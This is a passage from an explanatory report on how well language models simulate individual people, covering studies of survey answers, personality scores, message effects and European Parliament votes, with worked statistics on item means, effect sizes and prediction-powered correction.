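Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by how similar their answers were, did the same with the simulated respondents, and compared the groupings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored about 0.01 or less, and the other scored 0.133. A lobbyist who used such simulations to work out which legislators think alike would probably group them incorrectly.

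Accuracy was highest on questions where most people agree and for respondents who usually give common answers. It was lowest for people with rare answers, and the mega-study's first distortion would likewise make a simulation of the unusual director less accurate. But Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or stage of family life, and Park and colleagues found almost no gap by gender. These findings don't contradict the mega-study, where the reported gaps were by education, income, politics and religious attendance.

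A stranger who wants to simulate someone usually has no record of the person's survey answers and must rely on what the person has published. In November 2026, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested a version of this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person, and told the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as the author of the posts. They compared the resulting scores with the users' real trait scores, and also ran the questionnaire with no posts in the prompt.

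The posts helped in some cases. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. However, two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had an error of 0.47 without the posts. A rough calculation also suggests that 0.50 is unimpressive, because giving everybody the group's average score would do about as well. The users' openness scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so if they followed a bell curve, the average error of that guess would be about 0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50.

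GPT-4's error also varied widely with users' openness, from about 0.2 for the highest-scoring quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. A model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce this pattern, and it would look accurate on average because most of these users did score high. For someone with unusually low openness, a random draw from the general population's scores would have been more accurate than GPT-4's estimate from their posts.

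Adding posts didn't reliably reduce the error. When Di Cursi and colleagues fed six of the longest collections to GPT-4 in growing portions, the error fell for some traits and users, stayed flat for others and sometimes rose. They also tried giving the models a person's true trait scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 turned these into convincing questionnaire answers, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. So most of these models struggled to act out a personality even when they didn't have to infer it from someone's writing.

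This is weaker evidence about current systems than the Dutch study. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, very small by today's standards. Casual Facebook posts are also a poor substitute for a senator's speeches, which at least state positions. The finding most likely to apply to current systems is that a low average error can coexist with very large errors for unusual people, so anyone offered a simulation of a particular person should ask how it performs on people at the extremes.

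### The dispute over the interview study

The interview study is the main source of optimism about simulating individuals. Its lead author, Joon Sung Park, told Stanford HAI that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models given the interviews make fewer generalisations based on race. Peng and colleagues wrote that the results of the 2024 version are hard to evaluate because the data are not public and they could not tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

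They also pointed out that the 2024 study calculated its correlations differently. It correlated each participant's real and simulated answers across questions, whereas the mega-study correlated the real and simulated answers to each question across participants. The first method gives higher numbers because almost everyone agrees with some statements and almost no one agrees with others. A simulation that gave the average answer to each question would correlate well with most people, even if it used no information about them as individuals.

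In the revised study, simulations given only demographics produced personality scores that correlated at 0.73 with the participants' scores, but their average error was 0.65 points, the same as Park and colleagues got by predicting the sample's average for everybody. The correlation is probably high because it was calculated across each person's five traits. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, and a model can get that order right without any interview.

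The revision is in effect a reply to the mega-study. Park and colleagues removed the 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and reran several of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own participants. They confirmed the criticism for simulations based on demographics. On a subset of 200 people, these simulations agreed with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers combined agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

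Stereotyping also reversed, though by less. Simulations based on a short self-description leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 percentage points, while those given the interview and survey answers leaned towards the real person by 3.6. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%. Excessive rationality was the only distortion that did not change with richer material.

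These results are good evidence that simulations can match people more closely than the mega-study's did, but they don't show that the mega-study was wrong about its own questions. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, but they also predicted something easier. Most adults have fairly settled answers to the questions in the General Social Survey, and the strongest personas included the person's answers to neighbouring questions in it. In the mega-study, people reacted to an article, a job advertisement or an algorithm they had not seen before. Its personas were also detailed, so the amount of material probably doesn't explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is how closely the material relates to the question.

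The economic games support this reading, because none of the prompted simulations clearly beat predicting the sample's average choice, which had an error of 0.28. The games and the mega-study are probably better guides to an influence attempt than the survey results, because the target will be responding to a new proposal.

Outsiders still can't read the interviews, which Stanford holds and which participants agreed to release only for academic use. Researchers can download the code and apply for the participants' survey responses and the simulations' answers. This lets them check the scoring, but not how much each transcript revealed about the participant's survey answers. Park and two co-authors have co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and another co-author owns shares in it. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the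 first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards. Peng and colleagues have released both their data and their code, so other researchers can test their own methods on the same 164 outcomes.

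## Why more data and newer models have helped little

Peng and colleagues released their data, which let others investigate why giving a model hundreds of a person's answers improved the simulations so little. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) rescored the predictions from the mega-study and three other public datasets. They found that language models mostly predict how people in general answer a question. Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning did little to change this.

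### Splitting one answer into its parts

Suppose a survey asks several hundred company directors how strongly they support borrowing to pay for acquisitions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 60, but one director, a former auditor, answers 25.

The item mean is the average human answer to one question, here 60. The auditor's deviation from it is 25 − 60 = −35. A simulation that gave the item mean for every director would use no information about individual directors, but it would still look accurate on questions where most directors answer close to the average.

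Some of her deviation may be chance, perhaps because she read about a bankruptcy that morning. If she answered the question afresh on many days and averaged 32, the stable part of her deviation would be 32 − 60 = −28, and the other −7 would be noise. The stable part is the person-specific signal, which a simulation built from earlier information could in principle predict. It could not predict the noise.

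The person-specific signal also has two parts. If the auditor rates proposals of every kind 8 points lower than other directors do, then −8 is her general tendency, and the remaining −20 is specific to borrowing for acquisitions. Her answer is therefore

25 = 60 (item mean) − 8 (general tendency) − 20 (question-specific part) − 7 (noise)

An experienced adviser could probably guess the 60, and anyone who has worked with her knows she is hard to please. Someone who wants her vote for a debt-funded acquisition most needs to know about the −20.

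Nobody can ask a director the same question hundreds of times, but asking a large group twice is enough to estimate the size of each part. If S is the stable part of a deviation and N is the noise, which is unrelated from one occasion to the next, then

correlation between first and second deviations = Var(S) ÷ (Var(S) + Var(N))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The correlation therefore equals the stable share of the variance. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and the correlation was 0.612. So 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise.

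### How much the models predict

Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the real and the predicted answers, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain, so predicting 60 for everyone scores zero.

The table compares this share with ordinary accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the accuracy of using the average of the other participants' answers as the prediction for each participant. The datasets define accuracy differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

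| Dataset | Model | Variance explained | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 4.44% | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.28% | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| ANES, a survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 10.77% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.83% | 71.36 | 73.30 |

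The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. This comparison favors the item mean a little, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question. A new proposal has no such answers, so a model's estimate of the average may be the best available. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages across questions. A model may therefore be quite useful for estimating what a typical director would think, even if it can't predict how the auditor differs.

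The models' predictions did contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the variance explained never exceeded 0.036%.

Ahn and colleagues then used the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to work out which parts of a deviation the model was missing. For comparison, they predicted each person's later answer from that person's earlier one, which the model had not seen.

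| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Question-specific part | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Human inconsistency therefore can't explain most of the model's failure. The question-specific part is by far the largest, and the model recovers only about a tenth of it.

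By a rough calculation, adjusting the item mean as well as possible using GPT-4.1-mini's predictions would reduce a forecast's typical error by about 3%. Using the person's earlier answer instead would reduce it by about 21%, and perfect knowledge of the person-specific signal would reduce it by 38%.

The same analysis explains how Twin-2K-500 could report good results while Peng and colleagues reported poor ones for people from the same pool. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the model reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, while the item mean reached 92.6%. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents. Only six of the studies that favoured using them compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported how well the item mean would have done.

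One of the six was the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. In the revised study, simulations based on interviews did outperform always giving the most common answer, by about 10 percentage points. So a model with the right material can beat that baseline on some questions.

### Richer personas and newer models

Adding personal information did help in the mega-study. When GPT-4.1 was set to always choose its most probable answer, it explained 0.10% of the variance with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full persona. If about 61% of the variance is stable here too, even the full persona left more than nine-tenths of the predictable variance unexplained.

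Ordinary accuracy can hide even this improvement. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of Twin-2K-500 in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

In the mega-study, some newer models did slightly better than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse. The other models' released predictions were made at default settings, which add some randomness to the answers, so they should be compared with GPT-4.1 at its default setting.

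| Model with the full persona | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2.19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.44% |

Two other studies found no reliable benefit from changing the model. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini the full survey histories from Twin-2K-500 and asked them to predict purchases. Neither was consistently more accurate than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated answers could reduce the number of real people a study needs. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce that number. The simulations could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average.

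Giving a model more time to reason has had mixed results. In the mega-study, telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered the variance explained from 4.44% to 4.27%, although it helped at the default setting. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that reasoning raised the correlation across people by an average of about 0.04 in their three open models but barely changed accuracy. Reasoning also made each prediction take 3 to 21 times as long.

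Of these studies, only Park and colleagues' revision simulated people with a model released since mid-2026, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored about 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the survey, but it improved by about as much with demographics alone as with the interview. Adding the interview to demographics raised the score by 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus 5.5. The newer model therefore seems better at predicting how people of a given description answer, without getting more out of the interview. Exact-match scores can't settle this, and nobody seems to have applied Ahn and colleagues' method to Opus 5.5.

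### Fine-tuning and what the records contain

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. Ahn and colleagues found that this made the spread of the model's predictions more realistic, raising it on a typical question from 63% of the human figure to 93%. But the variance explained by the question-specific part of the predictions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

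As in the Dutch study, a model can produce the right range of answers but give them to the wrong people. If two directors answer 20 and 80, a simulation that gives 80 and 20 has the right range but is wrong about both. The fine-tuned model was also worse at predicting averages. The typical gap between its average answer to a question and the human average rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

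A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini did even worse on Twin-2K-500, where question-specific recovery fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. Both models are from 2025, and the teams that made them were not trying to maximise this measure, so a better training method might improve the results.

SocSci210 shows that fine-tuning can help on familiar questions. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-14B on people's answers in 170 studies and held back another 40. Ahn and colleagues found that one version explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in the training studies but only 0.73% in the held-back ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the held-back studies. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model did well on their survey, but it had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

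Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a much simpler method. It predicts a person's answers from a weighted sum of their survey records, with the weights chosen to fit other people's answers and a penalty on large weights. If former auditors tend to dislike debt-funded acquisitions, the regression can learn this from the auditors in its training data and apply it to one it hasn't seen. It explained 9.00% of the variance in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

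The records therefore contain more useful information than the models extracted, although the regression had the advantage of seeing other people's answers to the question. Even so, the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. A general record of a person's life and personality may not include much of what makes their answer to a question unusual.

Missing information is probably not the whole problem, though. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared people's reactions to adverts with those of simulations built from interviews with them, and concluded that prediction errors did not depend only on whether the interview contained relevant information. The simulations drew more on the person's background, while the real people responded more to what they saw or heard in the advert. A simulated director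 could likewise answer from her biography when the real director would respond to a particular slide.

### Methods that claim better predictions

The strongest evidence that more data can help comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann's German panel. With demographics alone, their best version of the open model Qwen 3 achieved an average correlation across people of 0.30, which rose to 0.59 with all the available answers. The higher figure is three times the mega-study's 0.197. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.59 means the model would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 56% in the mega-study.

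The extra answers also helped more on harder questions. For one version of Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on questions that the model had answered badly with no personal information, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest ones.

The test questions probably account for much of this success. Kinzinger and Hartmann held back a random fifth of the panel's questions, so the persona often included answers to closely related ones. Many of the test questions were about employment, housing, income or migration, and a person's answers about their job reveal a lot about their other answers on work. Only about 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann also didn't compare the simulations with the item mean. The result is good evidence that a model can fill gaps in a detailed record, but weaker evidence that it can predict a new opinion.

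Other methods select or reorganise the material. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each person's survey history under three headings: background, decision-making and values. For 100 people from Twin-2K-500, using these profiles instead of the raw history raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 for GPT-5.4 mini.

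Most of the gain came from questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. Adding the section on values to the background section raised accuracy on those questions by 2.42 points for nano and 3.20 for mini. The values section covered the person's budget and earlier answers about what they would pay. Adding the section on decision-making made no significant difference, and neither did letting the model infer more about the person from the same answers. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, rather than the individual questions, the overall gain was significant only for mini.

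Deng and colleagues achieved a larger gain on the same kind of question by selecting a few relevant answers. The gain was 5 percentage points, or 6.8 when they scored the predictions against the answers people gave on a second occasion. Like the ridge regression, their method had learned from other people's answers, which may explain part of its advantage.

Mehri and colleagues report that their trained descriptions also made it easier to tell users apart across conversations when GPT-5.4 mini simulated the users. This is an improvement in simulating individuals, but it concerns how they talk to an assistant. A simulation could reproduce a director's impatience and phrasing and still predict her vote incorrectly.

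### Why a recorded view may be worth more than a biography

In Twin-2K-500, the model did much better on one set of questions than on the rest. Participants had said how far they supported each of ten policies and estimated how many other people supported each one. The table gives Ahn and colleagues' results for the question-specific part, in percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set.

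| Questions | Stable | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| 29 other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the stable part for people's own policy views, but less than 1% for the 29 other questions, most of which came from experiments. Answers to those questions were nearly as stable, so there was almost as much to predict. A likely reason is that the personas contained facts related to policy views, such as party and ideology, but little related to how someone would respond in a particular experiment.

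The much older GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on the 2016 election survey. Its predictions explained 21.42% of the variance in people's ideology and 18.75% in their party identification, but only 0.05% in their patriotism.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate politicians, whose party and ideology are public. But they come from ordinary people with a wide range of political views. The model may have succeeded largely by distinguishing liberals from conservatives, which would not help a lobbyist choose between two senators from the same party. Politics was also one of the weaker subjects in the mega-study, so the advantage may not extend to every political question.

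Even on policy questions, people's own earlier answers recovered almost three times as much as the model did. A target's recorded view on the exact issue may therefore be more useful than a long biography. A lobbyist meeting a senator about a carbon tax would probably learn more from the senator's last remarks on carbon taxes than from another fifty pages about her career. The lobbyist could also read those remarks without building a simulation. Ahn and colleagues didn't test whether a model given the earlier answer would predict better than the answer alone.

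A public record is also a weaker guide than the earlier answers in this study. The participants had answered an identical question about four weeks before and had little reason to hide their views. A senator may have spoken years ago, about a different bill, to please a particular audience. For a new proposal, the closest evidence may be her view on a related issue, and its value depends on how closely she links the two issues. The record also shows only her views before anyone tried to persuade her, while the purpose of a rehearsal is to predict how those views would change.

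## Predicting how people respond to a message

A simulation can know that a director opposes a merger and still be wrong about which argument would change her mind. Suppose she would rate the merger at 30 out of 100 today. An argument about cost savings would leave her at 30, but news that a rival is preparing a bid would move her to 50. The change caused by a message is its treatment effect:

treatment effect = response with the message − response without it

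Here the effects are 0 and 20, and knowing that she starts at 30 reveals neither.

Researchers can't directly observe how a message changes one person's answer, because they never see how that person would have answered without it. Instead, they randomly assign people to see the message or not and compare the two groups' average answers. This gives a good estimate of the average effect but doesn't show whose answers the message changed. Most of the evidence on simulated responses is therefore about averages.

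### Five experiments on the same people

Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both their 1,052 participants and the simulations. The experiments test how a change in a situation alters people's judgments, for example whether people see a harm as greater when someone caused it on purpose. None tests a persuasive message as such.

The researchers measured each effect with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). If a message raises average support from 50 to 54 and the standard deviation is 20, d = 4/20 = 0.2. The table compares the effects on participants with the effects in simulations built by Claude Opus 5.5.

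| What the experiment tested | Participants | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and judgments of harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Emotional reactions to unfairness | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Perceived benefits of intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |
| Dehumanisation and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |

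The participants showed a statistically significant effect in the first four experiments and no significant effect in the fifth. Simulations given the interview reproduced this pattern, with or without the survey answers. Simulations given only demographics produced a significant effect in all five experiments.

The simulated sizes of the effects were much less accurate. Simulations given the richest material overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those given only demographics by 8.2. In the conflict experiment, if answers follow a bell curve, a random participant from the group with the higher average would score above one from the other group about 74% of the time. Among the simulations, this would happen more than 99.9% of the time. In the trust experiment, all 513 simulations given only demographics in one condition chose the same option, while only 1 of 539 chose it in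 the other condition.

Part of the exaggeration comes from simulated people being too alike. Less spread within each group makes d larger even if the difference between the averages is right. Park and colleagues calculate that this explains 37% of the exaggeration for the simulations with the richest material. The rest comes from simulated people reacting too strongly.

A newer model didn't solve the problem. In three of the four experiments where people showed a clear effect, Opus 5.5 with interviews overstated it more than the older GPT-4o did, judging by the sample sizes that the simulated effects imply.

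For the richest simulations, the simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. Without the conflict experiment, the correlation calculated from the table falls to 0.68. The 2024 version of the study reported a correlation of 0.98, but its figures also correlate less strongly, at about 0.75, when one experiment is left out. The researchers gave the human effect in that experiment as 9.45 in 2024 and now give it as 0.41.

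The first, second and fourth experiments are more informative for someone choosing between messages of similar strength. The human effects were 0.41, 0.37 and 0.33, too close to tell apart with about a thousand participants. The simulated effects were 0.81, 2.71 and 1.62, so a user would have concluded that one effect was more than three times as strong as another. These are only three experiments, and they did not test competing messages against each other. But they show how a simulation can distinguish strong effects from absent ones and still be unreliable about the effects in between.

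### Predicting hundreds of effects

Five experiments are too few to establish how well models predict effects in general. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects, which came from 105,165 participants, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

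The version published in 2026 covers a slightly different set of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain it. It was also high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so predicting average effects this well doesn't require privileged access to a company's best system.

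GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, which is compatible with a high correlation. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. A user would choose the most effective message but expect five times its real effect.

The researchers also tested the predictions on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually against the same outcome, much as a campaign compares drafts. The correlations were lower than in the first archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason is that the first archive mixes experiments on very different subjects, so predicting which subjects produce large effects is enough to raise the correlation. Competing messages about one subject tend to have more similar effects, which makes them harder to rank.

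Another approach is to train a model on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Ahn and colleagues later used it to test predictions about individuals. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned open models on individual participants' answers and tested them on experiments left out of the training data.

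Their strongest model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, matched the distribution of human answers in those experiments 36% better than before the training. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that it also outperformed GPT-4o by 13.2%, and that a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so by 12.1%. So even a small model can learn some general lessons from past experiments about how populations respond.

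But this measure compares whole distributions of answers. Ahn and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on this collection predicted individuals' responses very poorly in experiments outside its training data.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same five experiments, which reduced its median exaggeration from 4.9 times to 1.0. The model still predicted no effect in the experiment on unfairness, where people showed a clear one. Collecting such training data for a new message would already reveal the message's average effect.

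### An average effect can be right when the individuals are wrong

Wang and colleagues tested average effects and individual answers separately. They used 12 comparisons from Twin-2K-500, in each of which participants saw one of two versions of a classic problem about judgment or choice. GPT-4.1-mini had answered the same problems in the role of each participant, using a persona that left out that participant's answer.

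Much as Ahn and colleagues did with the item mean, the researchers subtracted the average for each version from the human and the simulated answers, then correlated what was left:

ρ = correlation(human answer − human average for that version, simulated answer − simulated average for that version)

One of the 12 comparisons tested framing, where the same options are described in different words. The effect was 0.761 in people and 0.941 in the simulations, a close match by the standards of this research. But ρ was 0.003, so the simulations gave almost no information about who answered higher or lower than others shown the same wording.

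Across the 12 comparisons, the median ρ was 0.028, and only two values were above 0.10. The highest, 0.260, was for a problem where the simulated average effect was in the wrong direction. Predicting the average effect well therefore doesn't imply predicting individual responses well, or vice versa.

The average effects were also less reliable here than in Hewitt and colleagues' archive. They matched the direction of the human effects in only seven of the 12 comparisons. In four they went in the opposite direction, and in one every simulated person gave the same answer. Much of this is probably because most of the problems are designed to catch people making systematic mistakes, and simulated people tend to be too rational. A persuasion technique that relies on such a mistake may be especially hard to test on a simulation.

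Wang and colleagues' ρ measures who gives higher answers after seeing a message, which isn't quite the same as whose answers the message changes most. A director who gives a high answer may have held that view all along. Park and colleagues came closer to measuring change by comparing effects between groups, such as liberals and conservatives or people with and without a degree. They divided the participants in six ways for each of five experiments, which gave 30 comparisons.

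Participants showed a statistically reliable difference in only two of the 30, about what chance would produce. The simulations built from interviews and survey answers showed 12 such differences, 11 of which were absent in the human data. The simulated differences were typically about twice as large as the human ones. A user might conclude from such a simulation that conservatives need a different argument, even though both groups would respond in much the same way.

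Some of the 11 may be real differences that the human groups were too small to reveal. The comparisons also can't show how much people differ within a group. But if most people do respond to a message similarly, a simulation could predict one person's response fairly well by predicting the average, without knowing anything about that person.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A user can correct an error in the average by asking a small number of real people. Suppose a company simulates 10,000 employees' reactions to a new policy and gets average support of 64. It then asks 200 of those employees. Their average support is 50, but the average for their simulations is 62. The simulations are 12 points too favourable, so the corrected estimate is 64 − 12 = 52.

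Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference. In general, with N simulated people and n people who have both a real and a simulated answer,

estimate = λ × (average of the N simulated answers) + average over the n people of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

The number λ sets how much weight the simulations get. With λ = 1 the formula gives the 52 above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the 200 real answers. As long as the 200 are a random sample of the employees, the method corrects the average no matter how biased the simulations are.

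The correction doesn't change who ranks above whom. If the simulations put both a sceptical and an enthusiastic employee at 62, subtracting 12 puts both at 50. Real answers from other people can show that the model's predictions are too optimistic in general, but not that it has failed to distinguish these two employees.

The same limit determines how many real people the simulations can replace. Even with unlimited simulated answers, they can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most ρ². A correlation of 0.260 gives 0.260² ≈ 6.8%, and one of 0.028 gives less than 0.1%. If a study planned for N₀ people and reached only n, the simulations can make up the missing precision only when

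ρ² > 1 − n/N₀

Wang and colleagues call a simulation statistically substitutable when it can replace some human answers without making the result less precise or less valid. For a study that is 10% short of participants, this requires ρ above about 0.316, which is higher than in any of their 12 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 500 samples with 90% of the original participants, and the simulations never compensated for the missing 10%.

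Wang and colleagues then used a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, where personal information should help because party membership bears directly on the answers. The study had asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties and to guess how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other viewed it about twice as negatively as it really did. The average ρ rose, reaching 0.222 for GPT-5.4, the best of six models. But the simulations still reduced the variance by at most 6.9%, even with λ chosen from the complete human data.

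The correction was much more effective on the averages. The gaps between people's guesses and reality ranged from about 24 to 38 points. GPT-5.4's initial estimates of these gaps, made for a different group of Americans, were off by an average of 26 points, almost as much as the gaps themselves. Correcting the estimates with 25 human answers reduced the average error to 14.5 points, and using 500 answers reduced it to 3.7.

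Some of this improvement was automatic, because the corrections came from the same survey that was used as the benchmark. Choosing λ from the small sample itself, as a real user would have to, often produced corrected estimates that were noisier than the human answers alone. More personal detail didn't reliably help either. Before correction, Qwen3.8-27B was off by 24 points when given only a person's party, and by 29 when given a summary of their whole profile.

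These results support using simulations alongside real participants. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka work out when different corrections improve precision and provide software for dividing a research budget between human answers and model predictions. They describe replacing human participants outright as unreliable.

### Testing on a public and on one official

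Predicted averages are useful for a message aimed at a large public. A campaign with forty drafts could simulate the average response to each, then test the best few on real people. The real test matters because the simulated effects are probably too large, and because choosing the best of many drafts tends to favour those that the simulation scores too highly.

The campaign shouldn't use the simulated effects to decide how many people to test. In the experiment on trust, detecting the human effect with 80% probability would take 145 people in each group. Judging by the effect in Park and colleagues' richest simulations, 8 would be enough. A campaign that tested 8 people per group would probably miss a real effect as small as the one in the human experiment.

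Someone preparing to meet one official can't correct the simulation in this way. The official will hear the proposal once, so there is no sample of her reactions from which to estimate the model's error. The user could ask former officials how they would respond, which would show whether the simulation makes officials in general too agreeable, but not whether this official differs from them.

Even perfect knowledge of messages' average effects would be of limited use for persuading a specific person. Suppose one argument raises support by 2 points more than another on average, but the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the first argument works better for about 58% of people. Using it instead of the second would raise average support among a million voters by 2 points, but choosing it for one official would be only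 slightly better than tossing a coin.

Now suppose a simulation could also predict these personal differences, with a correlation of 0.26, the highest in Wang and colleagues' 12 comparisons. This assumption is generous, because their correlation measures how well a simulation predicts which people give higher answers, and it may be harder to predict how two arguments affect the same person. The simulation would then pick the better argument about 61% of the time instead of 58%. If people varied less, the average would be a better guide, but a personal simulation would also add less.

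A persona might be more useful if it recorded times when the official changed her mind and what she had heard beforehand, but none of these experiments tested this. A user can check whether a simulated official responds to the content of an argument, for example by reversing the argument and seeing whether the reaction changes. Even if it does, the real official might react differently.

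## Simulating named officials, committees and boards

Unlike survey participants, officials have a public record. A member of parliament leaves speeches, interviews and hundreds of recorded votes, so a user can write a detailed persona without interviewing the member and check the simulation against real decisions. But most officials decide as members of an institution, so a forecast also depends on its rules, private bargaining and how members influence one another.

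A public record also increases the risk of leakage, in which the model reproduces a past vote from its training data instead of predicting it. Researchers can check for this by testing the simulation on votes held after the training data end, hiding or swapping names in the prompt, or asking the model what happened.

The simple baseline for a legislature is to predict that each member will vote with their party. Members of a party usually vote together, so this predicts most votes correctly if the parties' positions are known.

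### The European Parliament

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members on 47 major votes from 2024, for a total of 27,770 decisions. Each persona gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties). The prompt described each proposal using the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, in random order and without the names of speakers or parties. The model then voted for or against, or abstained.

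About 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. A model that always voted "for" would therefore be right 77% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two measures for each option:

precision = share of the model's predictions of that option that were correct

recall = share of the real votes for that option that the model predicted

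F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The weighted F1 score averages the F1 scores for the three options, weighting each by how often members chose it. Always predicting "for" gives that option a precision of 0.77, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.87. The other two options score zero, so the weighted score is about 0.77 × 0.87 (the exact figure was 0.666).

The best simulation, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to generate written reasoning before each vote, scored 0.793. Kreutner and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify speeches as for or against, and assumed that every member would vote the way their group's representative spoke. This baseline had the advantage of using the group each speech came from. It scored 0.762, achieving about three-quarters of the simulation's improvement over always predicting "for", even though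 it treated all members of a group as identical.

The table shows the scores for seven groups, ordered roughly from left to right.

| European group | Simulation | Group speaker's position | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Renew Europe | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
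| European People's Party | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
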